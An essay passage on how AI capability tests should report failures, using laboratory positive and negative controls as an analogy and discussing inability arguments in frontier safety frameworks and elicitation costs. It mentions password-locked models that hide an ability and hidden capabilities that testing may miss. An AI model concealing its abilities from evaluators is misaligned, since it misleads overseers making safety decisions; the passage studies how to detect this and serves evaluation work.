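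Even a score that has levelled off applies only to the conditions of the test. A model may stop improving because its scaffold makes it lose track of its work, and a better scaffold could raise the score again. Testers should report the prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets they used, and how much effort went into improving them. Trying one prompt is a very different search from having two engineers spend a month on the scaffold, even if the model fails both times.

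### Positive controls

A laboratory that finds no bacteria has to show that its test would have detected them. It does this with a positive control, a sample that should test positive if everything is working. The Ohio Water Microbiology Laboratory's *Media Quality-Control Procedures* (2007) require tests with pure cultures on every new batch of medium. The Illinois Administrative Code requires a positive control for each new lot of the filters used to collect bacteria from water.

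A negative control checks for the opposite error, a false positive. *10A N.C. Admin. Code 42D.0248* requires laboratories to check each lot of one medium with two coliform bacteria, which the medium should detect, and one non-coliform, which it should not. If all three gave a positive result, the medium would be useless for telling coliforms from other bacteria.

The simplest positive control for an AI test is a correct solution that the tester submits through the same software the model uses. If the marking program rejects it, no model could have passed. A wrong solution can serve as a negative control. This would have exposed the flaw in ComtradeBench's original marking, which gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

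Submitting a correct solution checks only the marking. To check the tools and budget as well, a tester can see whether any model succeeds under the same conditions. No model completed AISI's simulated attack Cooling Tower until a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. That success showed that the task is possible under those conditions, so another model's failure under them can't be put down to an impossible task. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had not completed the attack, so a report should name the exact version.

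Testers can also check their elicitation methods. A tester could hide a model's known ability behind a password, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, and ask a second team to recover the ability without knowing the password. If the team cannot do so, its failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

An easy control can give false confidence. A model's success on a five-minute programming task does not show that the test could detect the ability to do a week of programming, just as growth of *E. coli* does not show that a plate is free of harmful peroxide. The control should require about as many tokens and steps as the task of interest.

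A failure report with all this information might read as follows. "The model version named above failed all 20 attempts at this 32-step attack. Each attempt had 50 million tokens, a command line and the scaffold described below. The average number of steps completed rose from nine at 10 million tokens to 14 at 50 million and was still rising. Another model completed the attack twice in ten attempts with the same set-up."

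A reader of this invented report can tell that the attack is possible under these conditions, that the model's success rate is probably below 14%, and that a larger budget might change the result. A report that said only "The model cannot carry out the attack" would leave out all three findings.

### Using a lower bound in a safety decision

Failures matter most when a developer uses them to argue that a model is safe. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) call this an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause serious harm. Safety frameworks, the policies companies publish for managing such risks, typically set thresholds for capability or risk and describe the protections a company will use.

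Suppose a framework requires stronger protections for any model that can complete at least half of a set of simulated attacks. If a model completes 60%, and the tester has ruled out leaked answers and marking errors, it has crossed the threshold. If it completes 35% and its score is still rising as the testing budget increases, the tester has not shown that it is below the threshold. The developer could continue testing until the score levels off, or apply the protections now.

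Stelling and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. They also note that better scaffolds can make new protections necessary even if the model has not changed. But a margin may delay or restrict models that would have been harmless. The right size for the margin depends on how much harm a missed capability could cause and how thoroughly the tester has looked for it.

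Developers can promise this kind of testing in their frameworks only if they define what counts as thorough. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice any of the 12 had promised on each criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds.

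These scores cover many kinds of commitment, so they do not measure how well developers justify their elicitation in particular. The reviewers assessed only written promises, and a developer may test more thoroughly than it has promised. But the reviewers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A promise of "appropriate" elicitation would have the same weakness, because almost any amount of testing could satisfy it.

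Vague promises also make enforcement harder. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. An outsider could check whether a developer kept a promise to test with stated budgets and tools until the score stopped rising. Developers have a fair reason to want some flexibility, since the best methods change quickly. They could keep it by promising a minimum and reporting anything they tried beyond it.

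### The cost of looking further

Someone could object that this standard is too demanding. Testers can always try another prompt, a larger budget or a different scaffold, so a search for hidden abilities never ends. It is also expensive. AISI says evaluations that bring out a model's true capabilities are getting longer and more expensive, while rapid releases leave less time to run them. In one Epoch AI test, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software.

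Testers can save some of this money by repeating fewer runs. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes a tool that stops testing a model once its estimated score is precise or stable enough. In a typical evaluation, with 200 tasks and ten planned attempts at each, it cut 57% to 97% of the attempts without changing the overall conclusions. The tool stops more cautiously with weak models, because a few rare successes can matter a great deal.

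But this saving addresses only part of the objection. The tool makes it cheaper to measure a score under one protocol, but not to find out what would happen under another. Testers could spend the savings on larger budgets. AISI is also developing ways to predict expensive results from cheaper runs, though it still lists as an open question whether this can work.

Testers can report a failure honestly without searching endlessly. A tester who can afford to test at only one budget can say so, and the result will still be useful for comparing models tested in the same way. Thorough elicitation is worthwhile mainly when someone intends to rely on the failure, for instance to release a model with fewer protections. Even then, the tester can limit the claim to what a realistic attacker could afford. Testers have to review that limit as prices fall, because a criminal group may later be able to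 afford a run that only a government could pay for this year.

If every failure can be blamed on poor elicitation, no evidence could count against a claim of hidden ability. People who suspect a hidden ability should therefore say in advance which change they expect to help, such as a tenfold larger budget or a particular tool, and by how much. If the tester makes that change, the positive control succeeds and the model still fails, the suspicion becomes less plausible, although this does not prove that the ability is absent.
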